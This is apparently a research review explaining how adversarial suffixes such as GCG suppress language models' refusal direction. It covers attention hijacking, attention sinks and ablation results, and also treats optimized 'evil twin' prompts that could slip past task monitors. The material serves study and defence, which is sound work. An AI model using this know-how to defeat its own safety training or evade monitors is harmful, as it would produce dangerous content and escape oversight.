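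Function vectors also depend on the layout of the examples. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, presenting each as open-ended examples and as multiple-choice questions. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal across the two layouts, while vectors from one layout were very similar, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.90. In one test on Llama 3.1 70B, the antonym vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket, the character that starts a multiple-choice answer.

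Opiełka and colleagues also found attention heads whose outputs group by relation, regardless of the prompt's layout. The sum of these outputs, called a concept vector, made the model favour "sweet" as the opposite of "salty" whether the vector came from English, French or multiple-choice examples. But concept vectors had little effect unless the prompt already contained the task. The heads that produce them are also almost entirely different from the function-vector heads. These models represent relations abstractly, but that representation isn't the main driver of their answers.

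Different wordings of one instruction have more in common. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, wrote 200 rephrasings of each instruction in two pairs of tasks and recorded the activations of OLMo 2 models at the instruction's final token, which was always a full stop or a colon. A linear probe identified the task with over 98% accuracy. The team then copied these activations into a run in which a filler token replaced the instruction, and the correct answer moved up in the model's ranking. Copying two layers together typically did more than the sum of their separate effects:

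$$f(x_i \cup x_j) \ge f(x_i) + f(x_j)$$

where $f$ is the improvement and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the activations from two layers. A test that patches one layer at a time could therefore miss an instruction that is present. In the 1B models, attention heads behaved almost identically across most of the tasks in the early layers and differently later on, which led Bigoulaeva and colleagues to suggest that the instruction's activations select which later pathways the model uses.

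### Different units in OPT models

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, applied this kind of comparison to unreadable prompts. They asked two OPT base models, with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, to recall facts such as which continent a place is in. The prompts were handwritten templates, five-token prompts optimized with AutoPrompt, and soft prompts of five vectors.

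| OPT-1.3B | Handwritten | Optimized | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 28.8% | 46.1% | 58.0% |
| Perplexity of the prompt | 400 | 30,300 | not measured |
| Entropy of the output (lower means more concentrated) | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

The optimized prompts worked better than the handwritten ones even though they were about 75 times harder for the model to predict. Their success depended on what the model had learned, since the same search on three untrained copies of OPT-1.3B almost always produced prompts with 0% accuracy.

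Kervadec and colleagues compared the processing of different templates by looking at which units in the middle of each MLP were active. They counted a unit as active for a template if its value was above zero for more than 20% of the subjects, such as place names, inserted into the template. The overlap between two templates is the number of units active for both, divided by the number active for at least one. Templates of the same kind overlapped by 33% to 66%, and templates of different kinds by 13% to 26%.

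Pairs of handwritten templates that activated more of the same units also produced the same answer more often, with correlations of 0.66 in the smaller model and 0.60 in the larger. For pairs of one handwritten and one optimized template, the correlations were 0.01 and 0.13. Two prompts could therefore produce the same answers while activating mostly different units.

To find out what these units respond to, Kervadec and colleagues selected those that were often active for one kind of prompt, rarely active for the other two, and influential on the output according to their gradients. They then checked which words and symbols in Wikipedia activated each unit most. Units typical of handwritten prompts responded to ordinary words such as "why" and "noticed". Those typical of soft prompts responded to punctuation, code and unusual characters. In the smaller model, units typical of optimized prompts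 mostly responded to programming terms. The researchers tentatively suggest that only natural prompts activate a genuinely linguistic circuit.

For optimized prompts, this conclusion rests on four units in each model, and in the larger model they also responded to many regular words. An optimized prompt contains odd tokens, so units that respond to odd tokens may become active whether or not they help retrieve the fact. The gradients give some evidence that they do help, but the team didn't switch the units off to check. The overlap between handwritten and optimized prompts tended to be higher in the larger model, so low overlap may partly reflect how small these models are.

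### What optimized prompts contain

In their 2025 paper, Melamed and colleagues searched for evil twins, unreadable prompts that reproduce an ordinary prompt's replies, on far more models. Seventeen were open models of up to three billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 families, and eight of these were instruction-tuned. They trained the 18th themselves on synthetic stories simple enough for a three-year-old. Its vocabulary consists of whole words, so its optimized prompts are easier to inspect than strings of word fragments.

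They measured the influence of each token by deleting it and computing how far the replies moved:

$$s_i = d_{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{-i})$$

where $p_{-i}$ is the prompt without token $i$. In most prompts, one token mattered much more than the rest. Take the prompt "Construct a web address for a book recommendation website." in Pythia 1.4B. Its full stop scored 4.00 and "Construct" scored 2.04. In the twin, the final cluster of punctuation scored 3.68, followed by "URL" with 2.65. The second most influential token in the unreadable version therefore has an obvious connection to the request.

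Punctuation was the most common type of top-ranked token in the base models. Melamed and colleagues attribute this to position, since punctuation usually comes last and the final token strongly affects what a model writes next. Deleting a full stop also makes a base model more likely to finish the sentence instead of starting a new one, which would change the reply even if the full stop held no information about the request. In the OLMo results, the final punctuation mark did hold the instruction, which suggests that losing this information also contributes, but deleting tokens can't separate these effects.

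Nouns were the most common type at all other ranks, and at every rank in the instruction-tuned models. But they were also the most common type among tokens with hardly any influence, which weakens the evidence that nouns drive the output.

Natural and optimized prompts depend on nouns and punctuation to a similar degree, but they differed more clearly in how common their tokens were. For Pythia 1.4B and the story model, where token counts from the training data were available, the optimized prompts used rarer tokens than the natural ones. They also used the vocabulary more evenly. On a scale where 1 means that every token in use appears equally often, the natural prompts for Pythia scored 0.80 and the optimized prompts 0.93. For the story model, the scores were 0.71 and 0.90.

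Melamed and colleagues suggest that rare tokens may be under-trained, like glitch tokens, and so give the search a stronger signal. A simpler explanation is that most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, so a search that ignores frequency will pick many of them. The search picks tokens nearly evenly, which fits this explanation. Rare tokens also aren't essential, since evil twins made only from tokens found in a body of English text worked about as well.

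### Separable activations without a separate mechanism

To compare the activations, Melamed and colleagues took the vector at the last token in each layer and ranked its coordinates by how much their averages differed between natural and optimized prompts:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h^{\text{natural}}_{i,j} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} h^{\text{optimized}}_{i,j}$$

The probes described earlier were accurate using only the top few coordinates. Kervadec and colleagues had also trained classifiers to separate the two kinds of prompt in OPT. These worked on every layer and on types of fact absent from their training data.

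The probes may be detecting something superficial, such as the last token. Natural prompts tend to end in a full stop and their optimized counterparts in an unusual cluster of symbols, and the vector at the last position starts as the embedding of the token there. In the control tests, the probes were near chance at separating natural prompts from other natural prompts, as they should be, but also at separating natural prompts from randomly generated ones. The second result is odd because random strings should look at least as unnatural as optimized prompts, so it isn't clear what property the probes were using.

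Melamed and colleagues set the coordinates that best distinguish optimized prompts from natural-language prompts to zero, one layer at a time, and compared the model's ten most likely next tokens before and after. This had a much larger effect than zeroing random coordinates but, as noted earlier, disrupted both kinds of prompt about equally in most layers. In some models, the first and last layers had the strongest effects. The researchers had expected more disruption to optimized prompts, because these are more fragile when someone changes their tokens. Greater disruption would also be expected if optimized prompts worked through a mechanism of their own.

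This is evidence against a separate mechanism, but it is not conclusive. Ranking coordinates by their raw difference favours those with large values, and removing large values may disrupt any prompt. A more specific intervention would replace the twin's coordinates with those of the original prompt. If the twin still worked, the difference between the two sets of coordinates would be irrelevant to its effect.

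### Following a pair of prompts through the layers

The last experiment in the paper tracks how each pair of prompts diverges and converges. After every layer, Melamed and colleagues took the vector at the last position and converted it into next-token probabilities, as if the network ended there:

$$P^{(\ell)}(\cdot \mid p) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h^{(\ell)})\right)$$

LN is the model's final rescaling step and $W_U$ holds its output embeddings. The researchers then computed the KL divergence between the probabilities for the natural prompt and those for its twin. In the instruction-tuned models, the pairs were similar in the early layers, gradually diverged in the middle layers and became similar again in the last few. In the base models, the pairs tended to differ more in the early layers, but they also converged sharply near the end.

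The convergence at the end comes from how the team made the prompts. After the last layer, the converted vector is the model's prediction for the first word of the reply, and the search had optimized each twin to match the original's replies. The team also discarded every twin whose replies diverged by more than 10, so the remaining pairs had to end up close together, whatever happened in the earlier layers. The experiment does show, however, that the match appears late.

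The early similarity may also come simply from the chat template, which puts the same tokens after every request. If the instruction-tuned models received their prompts in this form, the vectors at the last position began as the same embedding and could differ only after attention brought in information from the prompt. Base models have no such template, so their two vectors would start from different tokens and differ immediately, as they did.

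A shared instruction should be easiest to find in the middle layers, where function vectors have their strongest effects. The divergence there may not be evidence against one, because readable paraphrases might also diverge and the comparison has no baseline of them. Converting the vectors into words is also a poor way to compare instructions. Todd and colleagues' copies of function vectors gave almost the same words as the originals but worked much less well, and function vectors for the same relation can point in nearly unrelated directions. The results therefore show that the two prompts share an output, but not whether they share a representation of the instruction.

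Behavioural evidence makes it plausible that models process readable and unreadable prompts in partly the same way. When Duan and colleagues rewrote arithmetic problems as unreadable text, models often solved them, which would be hard without recovering some of their content. However, the unreadable versions kept many of the original words, and they described problems instead of giving instructions.

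### An experiment that would tell

Activation patching could show whether an unreadable prompt makes a model encode a simple task. Suppose a search finds an unreadable string that makes a model give the antonym of whatever adjective follows, including adjectives not used in the search. A researcher would run the model on the string, copy the activations from its last token, and insert them into a run that contains only a filler token and the word "clean". The copied activations can't contain the answer because the string comes before any adjective. If the model writes "dirty", they must encode the task. Activations from random strings should not produce "dirty", and those from a string that elicits comparatives should produce "cleaner".

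This would show that the string creates a representation of the task, but that representation might differ from the one a readable instruction creates. To check, the researcher would use only readable prompts to find the direction that separates antonym instructions from comparative ones, then remove that direction while the model processes the unreadable string. If the string depends on the same representation, removing the direction should make the string fail about as often as it makes a readable paraphrase fail, and reversing the direction should make the model give comparatives.

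The choice of layers and positions would affect the result. Instructions in OLMo had more effect when several layers acted together, so a failure with single layers would prove little. The best position is also uncertain. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found the instruction at its final token, before the model had read the query. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), which studied tasks set by examples, effective function vectors tended to appear only at the colon just before an answer. A test at that later position would need a different query in the second run to distinguish copying the task from copying the answer. It could still test each unreadable string separately, since *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) extracts function vectors from individual prompts instead of averaging over many.

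If the patch transfers the task and the string stops working when the readable direction is removed, the two prompts share a representation. If the patch transfers the task but the string still works after the removal, the string sets the same task through other components, much as examples and written instructions use mostly different attention heads. If the patch fails across layers and positions where patches from readable paraphrases succeed, the string probably steers the output in some other way. The second outcome would be a particular problem for monitoring because, as Davidson and colleagues warn, a monitor built to recognize a task from one kind of prompt may miss the same task in disguise.

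## The refusal direction and how suffixes suppress it

In many chat models, a single direction in the residual stream largely controls refusal. Researchers can therefore measure whether an unreadable suffix changes activity along the same direction that controls ordinary refusals, which makes refusal better suited to this kind of test than most behaviours.

### A difference between two averages

To find this direction, Arditi and colleagues collected 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, such as a request to describe two benefits of going to college. They ran a chat model on each and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens after the request. For layer $\ell$ and position $i$, the candidate direction is

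$$r_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t \in \text{harmful}} x_i^{(\ell)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t \in \text{harmless}} x_i^{(\ell)}(t)$$

where $x_i^{(\ell)}(t)$ is the activation for instruction $t$, and $n$ and $m$ are the sizes of the two sets. Suppose that two harmful requests have the activations $(5, 1)$ and $(3, 3)$, and two harmless ones have $(0, 1)$ and $(2, 3)$. The averages are $(4, 2)$ and $(1, 2)$, so the difference is $(3, 0)$. The second coordinate varies from request to request within each set, but it cancels because it doesn't separate one set from the other.

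A model with 24 layers and five template positions gives 120 candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues chose among them using a separate set of requests. Removing the direction had to make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests while barely changing its predictions for harmless ones, and adding it had to make the model refuse harmless requests. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only encode the first word of a refusal, such as "I". The chosen directions came from layers between a quarter and just over three-quarters of the way through the network.

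### Removing and adding the direction

The main tests covered 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues first removed the direction at every layer and position while the models answered 100 new harmful requests. The models normally refused nearly all of these, but without the direction they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. The researchers then added the direction at a single layer while the models answered 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse those too. The direction was therefore necessary for refusing harmful requests and sufficient for refusing harmless ones, as defined earlier.

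Judging the answers required both a search for stock refusal phrases, such as "I cannot", and a classifier that detects harmful content. When asked how to make a bomb, one model with the refusal direction removed gave what was essentially a recipe for a bath bomb, with baking soda and Epsom salt, which contained no refusal phrase and nothing harmful. Another model began with a refusal phrase and then answered the request anyway.

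The "refusal direction" is named for its effect and may not represent refusal itself. The models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the two averages differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model is about to refuse. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could stand for "harm" or "danger". Gemma's claim that yoga could be dangerous fits either reading. The direction also doesn't cover every kind of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models without their safety direction still refused about 30% to 50% of prompts that call for a refusal for other reasons, such as incomplete requests.

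The result also holds in OLMo-3 7B, a newer model that answers directly. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that removing the direction cut the model's refusal rate from 25% to zero and hardly changed its moral judgements. The base model had only a weak version of this direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.155 to the final one, so most of it must have formed when the developers trained the model to be an assistant.

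The direction gives less control over models that write out their reasoning before answering. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four of these models on 24 requests that all four normally refuse. They tried removing two versions of the direction, one from the template tokens and one from the reasoning. With the better version for each model, harmful compliance averaged between 0.56 and 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the direction also typically lowered performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%, whereas the earlier models lost very little.

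A reasoning model's decision to refuse seems to depend partly on the reasoning it writes. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered the activations of a reasoning version of Llama 8B. This reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the original reasoning, 70% when they deleted it, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under the steering. The main studies of suffixes and the refusal direction used models that answer directly, so their results may not apply to reasoning models.

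### One suffix in a small model

Arditi and colleagues then examined how an adversarial suffix affects the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their 13 models. They took 128 harmful instructions that the model refused and one suffix that worked on many requests. They ran each instruction alone, with that suffix, and with a fresh random suffix of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the refusal direction at the last position before the answer.

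Similarity to the refusal direction was high for the harmful instructions and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions. The eight attention heads that normally add most to the refusal direction added much less, because the suffix drew their attention away from the instruction.

The random suffixes show that adding meaningless tokens isn't enough to suppress the direction. The experiment included no optimized suffixes that failed, so it doesn't show whether suppression separates suffixes that work from those that don't. Arditi and colleagues call the analysis limited because it covers only one model and one suffix. They also point out that an earlier study found that adversarial suffixes changed a model's representation of harmfulness only slightly. Both findings could be right if models represent harmfulness and refusal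 separately.

### Ten thousand suffixes for each model

In a much larger study, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) compared suffixes that work with suffixes that don't to learn why a suffix made for one request often works on others. For each of four chat models (Qwen2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B), they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 pairs per model. Llama 3 70B judged whether each attack had succeeded, and a human checker agreed with it on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000 answers.

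The suffixes varied widely in strength, and some requests were vulnerable to many of them. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. Ball and colleagues plotted the refusal direction across each model's layers and found that the three most successful suffixes suppressed it strongly, while the three least successful barely changed it.

To analyse all the pairs, they defined three measures. Let $v$ be the refusal direction, $a_i$ the activation for request $i$ alone, and $a_{ij}$ the activation for the same request followed by suffix $j$. **Refusal connectivity** is how strongly the request activates the direction before anyone adds a suffix:

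$$c_i = a_i \cdot v$$

**Suffix push** is how far the suffix lowers that value:

$$\Delta_{ij} = a_i \cdot v - a_{ij} \cdot v$$

**Orthogonal shift** is how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions together:

$$\delta_{ij} = \lVert a_{ij}^{\perp} - a_i^{\perp} \rVert$$

where $a^{\perp}$ is the activation without its component along $v$.

Suppose the refusal direction is $(1, 0)$, and a suffix moves a request's activation from $(4, 1)$ to $(1, 3)$. The refusal connectivity is 4. The first coordinate falls from 4 to 1, so the push is 3. The second rises from 1 to 3, so the orthogonal shift is 2. A suffix that moved the activation to $(1, -1)$ would have the same push and orthogonal shift, even though it would move the second coordinate the opposite way. In a real model, with thousands of dimensions, suffixes with equal orthogonal shifts could be changing the activation in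 entirely different ways.

### How well the three measures predict success

Ball and colleagues used the three measures together in a logistic regression to estimate the log-odds that a suffix succeeds on a request. The suffix-request pairs aren't independent, because each suffix and each request appears in many of them, so the regression also includes a separate baseline for every suffix and every request. Each coefficient below is the change in log-odds when one measure rises by one standard deviation and the other two are at their averages.

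| Model | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Variance explained by the measures | Variance explained with request and suffix baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 | 69% | 84% |
| Vicuna 13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 | 50% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 | 59% | 83% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 | 19% | 66% |

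Push has the largest coefficient in every model except Vicuna. For a typical request and suffix in Qwen, the regression predicts about a 3% chance of success when all three measures are average, and about 39% when push is one standard deviation higher. In Llama 3.2, which is much harder to attack, the same increase raises the predicted chance from 0.14% to 0.41%.

When Ball and colleagues tested each measure alone, refusal connectivity predicted attack success only in Vicuna. When the regression also included push, requests with higher connectivity were significantly harder to attack in Qwen and Llama 2 as well. The activation left along the refusal direction is the connectivity minus the push, so a push of 3 leaves 1 for a request that starts at 4, but 3 for a request that starts at 6. If suffixes also tend to push high-connectivity requests further down, the two effects could cancel and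 hide the effect of connectivity when the regression leaves out push.

In Vicuna, connectivity matters even more than push, but the suffixes may not be the only reason. Vicuna answers some harmful requests without any suffix, and the number of pairs implies that the regression included those requests. They would count as successes for nearly every suffix, and they probably have low connectivity.

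Orthogonal shift predicted success in all four models when tested alone, with coefficients from 0.08 in Vicuna to 2.54 in Llama 2. When it was tested together with push, its effect shrank, and in Vicuna and Llama 2 it became negative. This is probably because suffixes that move the activation a long way usually move it both along the refusal direction and across it, so the coefficient for orthogonal shift alone reflects the effect of push. A few specific directions other than refusal could still matter a great deal, because orthogonal shift measures only how far the activation moves, not in which directions.

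The three measures explain more than half of the variance in success for Qwen and Llama 2 but less than a fifth for Llama 3.2. Adding the baselines raises the figure for Llama 3.2 to 66%, so requests and suffixes must differ in other ways that affect success on that model.

### Similar requests and other models

Ball and colleagues found that a suffix made for one request works slightly better on new requests that are similar in meaning. This held in all four models, whether they measured similarity with the attacked model's own activations or with a separate model built to compare sentences. With the sentence model, the coefficients for similarity ranged from 0.04 to 0.23. With the models' own activations, they were 0.65 in Qwen, 0.62 in Llama 2, 0.27 in Llama 3.2 and 0.06 in Vicuna. Similarity never explained more than 4.8% of the variance. All of these effects were statistically significant,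 but with 990,000 observations even a very small effect can be.

Similarity between requests only weakly affects whether a suffix transfers, which suggests that suffixes don't mainly work by changing what the model takes the request to be about. A suffix that disguised one topic should transfer far better to closely related requests. Pushing the model away from refusal, however, could work on any topic.

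To study transfer between models, Ball and colleagues analysed 9,900 pairs in each direction between Qwen and Llama 3.2. Suffixes made for Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes made for Qwen did on Llama 3.2, which suggests that a search against a better-defended model finds stronger suffixes. The pattern for transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen resembled the one within Qwen, with coefficients of 1.34 for push, −1.26 for connectivity and 0.53 for orthogonal shift. The measures explained 35% of the variance.

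For transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2, none of the three measures significantly predicted success, and together they explained only 4% of the variance. Hardly any of these attacks succeeded, so the regression cannot show whether push matters for transfer in this direction.

### Changing the push to see what happens

These regressions show only associations, so Ball and colleagues also tried to change the measures directly. They had Vicuna write ten rephrasings of each request and found that versions with lower connectivity were easier to attack, though the correlations were only −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama 3.2. Even these small effects are hard to interpret because rephrasing a request can change more than its connectivity.

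Ball and colleagues tested this more directly by rewarding GCG for finding suffixes with a large push. They used Llama 3.2 and 20 requests, and tested 40,000 pairs at each reward strength. Without the reward, 1.38% of the attacks succeeded. The best setting raised this to 2.14%, but the two strongest settings lowered it to about 1%. In a smaller test that rewarded orthogonal shift instead, successes rose from 29 to 53 out of 2,000, then fell to 2 at the strongest setting.

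The improvement at moderate strengths is some evidence that push helps cause success. But GCG must also make an agreeable opening likely, and a strong reward for push can outweigh that goal. The decline at higher strengths may therefore only show that the search was no longer finding good openings, not that push stops helping.

### Why suppression may not be the whole mechanism

How strongly a suffix pushes activations against the refusal direction could correlate closely with its success even if suppression were partly a by-product. GCG's usual loss has no term for the refusal direction and only rewards an agreeable opening. When a model is about to agree, its activations are likely to resemble those for harmless requests, however the suffix caused this, so the value along the refusal direction would tend to fall in any successful attack.

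In the removal tests, taking the direction away was enough to make a model comply, so its suppression is unlikely to be only a by-product. However, those tests removed the direction completely, at every layer and position. The suffix studies measured a partial reduction near the end of the prompt, which may not be enough. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) reports that refusal forms most actively before the final token, so the end of the prompt may also be the wrong place to look.

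A better test would be to run the model on a successful attack, add back as much of the refusal direction as the suffix had removed, and see whether the refusal returned. This test would need careful controls. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied a different attack, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. Replacing the activations there with the average for harmful requests restored refusal every time, but so did using the average for harmless requests. Adding only a direction for harm worked better than adding random directions of the same size, but the random ones still produced a third to a half of the effect.

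Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test for GCG in *From Stories to Features*. They built directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception, from the model's average activations on stories about each concept. GCG attacks shifted several safety-related directions. Steering the model against these shifts reduced harmful answers without making it refuse more harmless requests. The shifts therefore seem to help cause the harmful answers, but the intervention covered several directions, so it can't show how much of the effect came from refusal alone.

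Other evidence suggests that an attack can succeed while much of the refusal signal survives. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) examines successful attacks on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, made with GCG and several other methods. The refusal direction stayed substantially active in the middle layers. Some attention heads, mostly in early layers, contributed much less to it under attack, while others in the middle layers contributed more. Suppressing eight of the early heads made the models answer over 95% of the requests they had refused. Suppressing a few components can therefore be enough to bypass refusal, though Yin and colleagues note that real attacks may also work in other ways.

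This seems to conflict with the near-complete suppression in Qwen 1.8B, but the studies measured different things. Arditi and colleagues measured the whole residual stream at the last position, whereas Yin and colleagues measured each component's contribution. If one head adds 3 along the refusal direction and another subtracts 3, their total is zero even though the first head still responds to the harmful request. Yin and colleagues found strong positive contributions from some heads and strong negative ones from others, so cancellation could explain part of the difference. The models and the mix of attacks also differed.

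Attacks don't all suppress the same thing. *HARC* (2026) found that PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request, could succeed while the refusal direction was active. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested attacks on a version of Llama 3 8B trained to have five refusal directions. GCG lowered all five by only 10% to 15%, whereas PAIR and another attack lowered two of them by more than half. That model was unusually resistant to attack, so the small reductions under GCG may partly reflect failed attacks.

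Ben-Tov and colleagues think the flow of attention from the suffix to the template tokens shows more directly how a suffix moves the model away from refusal, but they do not settle which directions that flow changes.

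## How a suffix captures attention before the answer begins

An adversarial suffix comes after the request, and each position in a chat model can attend only to earlier ones. The vectors at the request's positions are therefore the same with or without the suffix. The suffix can change only what follows it, namely the template tokens that open the assistant's turn and the words of the answer. Ben-Tov and colleagues traced which of these two routes an attack depends on.

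A different method also points to the template tokens. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* searches for the smallest set of activations that can be patched to make a jailbroken model refuse. In the earlier layers, the selected activations were spread across the prompt. In the middle layers, they were mostly at template tokens and punctuation, though some of the punctuation was in the request. This suggests that much of the information that determines whether the model refuses has reached the end of the prompt by the middle layers.

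### Cutting the suffix off from the template

Ben-Tov and colleagues ran 300 GCG searches on Gemma 2 2B and kept intermediate suffixes as well as final ones, which gave them 1,200. They took attacks that worked and used attention knockout to stop the template tokens from attending to the suffix, while the words of the answer could still attend to it directly. Most of the attacks then failed, so the direct route from the suffix to the answer usually isn't enough for an attack to work.

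Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the knockout after supplying an affirmative opening themselves, and the attacks still depended on the blocked connection. The suffix must therefore do more to the template tokens than make them produce an agreeable first word. The test ruled out the possibility that the original knockout had only changed the first word of the reply from "Sure" to "I", with the refusal following from there. This was a serious possibility because safety training often affects mainly the first few words of a reply.

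The knockout also gives more weight to everything else, including the harmful request, which might be why the refusals returned. As a separate check, the team matched 300 successful attacks with 300 failed ones and used activation patching. They copied activations at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, and this could make the failed attack succeed. The template tokens therefore hold enough information to make an attack work on a prompt where it would otherwise fail, which the knockout's side effects wouldn't explain.

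Patching can't show how the information reached the final template token. In the last layers, the vector there is little more than a prediction of the answer's first word, so copying it would transfer agreement regardless of what caused it. But the knockout identifies the suffix as the source.

### A score for dominance

These tests locate the route but don't measure how much travels along it. Attention weights alone would be a poor measure, since a token can receive a large weight and still add almost nothing if its value vector is tiny. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the vectors that attention adds. In a given layer, the attention output at template position $i$ is a sum of contributions from all the positions it can attend to:

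$$Y_i = \sum_{j \le i} Y_{j \to i}, \qquad Y_{j \to i} = \sum_h a_{ij}^{(h)}\, W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)} x_j$$

Here $a_{ij}^{(h)}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to position $j$, $x_j$ is the vector there, $W_V^{(h)}$ produces its value, and $W_O^{(h)}$ maps the result back into the residual stream. If $Y_S$ is the sum of the contributions from one part of the prompt, such as the suffix, that part's dominance is

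$$D_S = \frac{Y_S \cdot Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

This is the fraction of the total output that the part accounts for, measured along the direction of the total.

Suppose the total is $(3, 4)$, to which the suffix contributes $(2.4, 3.6)$, the instruction $(0.3, 0.1)$ and the rest of the prompt $(0.3, 0.3)$. The squared length of the total is $9 + 16 = 25$. For the suffix, the dot product is $2.4 \times 3 + 3.6 \times 4 = 21.6$, so its dominance is $21.6/25 = 0.864$. The instruction's is $1.3/25 = 0.052$ and the remainder's is $2.1/25 = 0.084$. The three scores always sum to 1, but if one part points against the total, its score is negative and the others add up to more than 1.

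The dominance score doesn't show what effect the suffix's contribution has. If the refusal direction in this example is $(0.6, -0.8)$, the suffix changes the value along it by $1.44 - 2.88 = -1.44$, which makes refusal less likely. If the direction is $(0.8, 0.6)$, the same contribution raises the value by 4.08. Dominance is 0.864 in both cases. A long, harmless postscript could also score highly.

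The request can still influence the answer when the suffix's dominance is high. Suffix positions can attend to the request, so a template token that attends to the suffix may receive some information about the request indirectly. The dominance score counts all of this as coming from the suffix. This indirect route may partly explain how an attacked model can still answer the request. The words of the answer can also attend to the request directly.

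GCG suffixes had unusually high dominance compared with other kinds of suffix, which is why Ben-Tov and colleagues call the effect hijacking. Among the GCG suffixes, those with higher dominance tended to have higher universality, meaning they worked on a larger share of requests. The correlation was 0.55 in Gemma 2 2B at layer 20, about three-quarters of the way through the network, and 0.62 in a Qwen model at layer 21.

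A correlation of 0.55 leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained, so other properties of a suffix must matter too. The 1,200 suffixes also aren't independent, because each search produced about four of them. Later suffixes in a search have been optimized for longer, which could raise both dominance and universality even if neither affects the other. Comparing only the final suffix from each search would remove most of this problem, but interventions address it more directly.

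### Turning the hijacking up and down

Ben-Tov and colleagues intervened both to increase hijacking and to reduce it. When they changed the search to favour stronger hijacking, the resulting suffixes were up to five times as universal in some cases, with no extra computation. The change might also have affected other properties of the suffixes, so this is weaker evidence than an intervention on a finished attack.

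The researchers found the strongest 1% of the contributions and scaled them down while the model ran. Attack success fell from about 60% to 9%, 16% and 24% in three models, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. The prompts were the same before and after, so the change must have come from weakening those contributions. The small loss on ordinary tasks suggests that responses to normal prompts rarely depend on a few very large contributions, or at least don't need them at full strength.

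The starting rate of 60% depends on the mix of prompts the team chose for the test, so it doesn't measure how vulnerable the models are. The relative reductions of 60% to 85% are more informative. All the attacks were GCG prompts optimized against models without the defence. An attacker who knew about the suppression could run the search with it in place and might find suffixes that spread their influence over many moderate contributions. Attacks written in ordinary prose may also work through a different mechanism.

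### Suffix tokens as attention sinks

Ben-Tov and colleagues show that the suffix takes over attention, but their score doesn't explain why these particular tokens attract so much of it. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, connects the effect to attention sinks, which occur in nearly all language models.

An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than its meaning justifies, such as the first token of the text, a punctuation mark or a template marker. An attention head must distribute all of its attention even when nothing earlier in the text is relevant, and the surplus goes to the sinks. Models come to rely on them. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* reports that models began to write gibberish when software deleted the oldest tokens of a long conversation to save memory, which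 removed the sinks at the start. Keeping the first four tokens prevented this and let the models process more than four million tokens instead of failing after thousands.

Tokens in adversarial suffixes also tend to become sinks. In the ICML study, amplifying the influence of these sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it reduced success by up to 84%. These are the largest effects found, and they are relative changes, so a 276% rise would take a success rate of 10% to about 38%. Changing the sinks moved attack success in both directions across several models and suffix-based attacks, which suggests that the sinks contribute to the attacks and are not just a by-product.

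According to the study, the sinks work through the refusal direction. Each one slightly changes the residual stream along that direction, and the changes add up from layer to layer. If a request starts with a value of 4 along the refusal direction and the sinks subtract 0.15 in each of 20 layers, the value ends at 1. This would explain why the direction looks thoroughly suppressed at the end of the prompt. The changes also show which way the suffix pushes, which the dominance score does not measure.

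But an ordinary attention sink should have almost no effect. In an ICLR 2025 paper covering models of many sizes, Gu, Pang and colleagues found that sinks store surplus attention that may contribute nothing to the values a head computes. Such a sink has a large attention weight but a value vector near zero. If suffix sinks were the same, their dominance would also be near zero, but Ben-Tov and colleagues found high dominance for suffixes as a whole.

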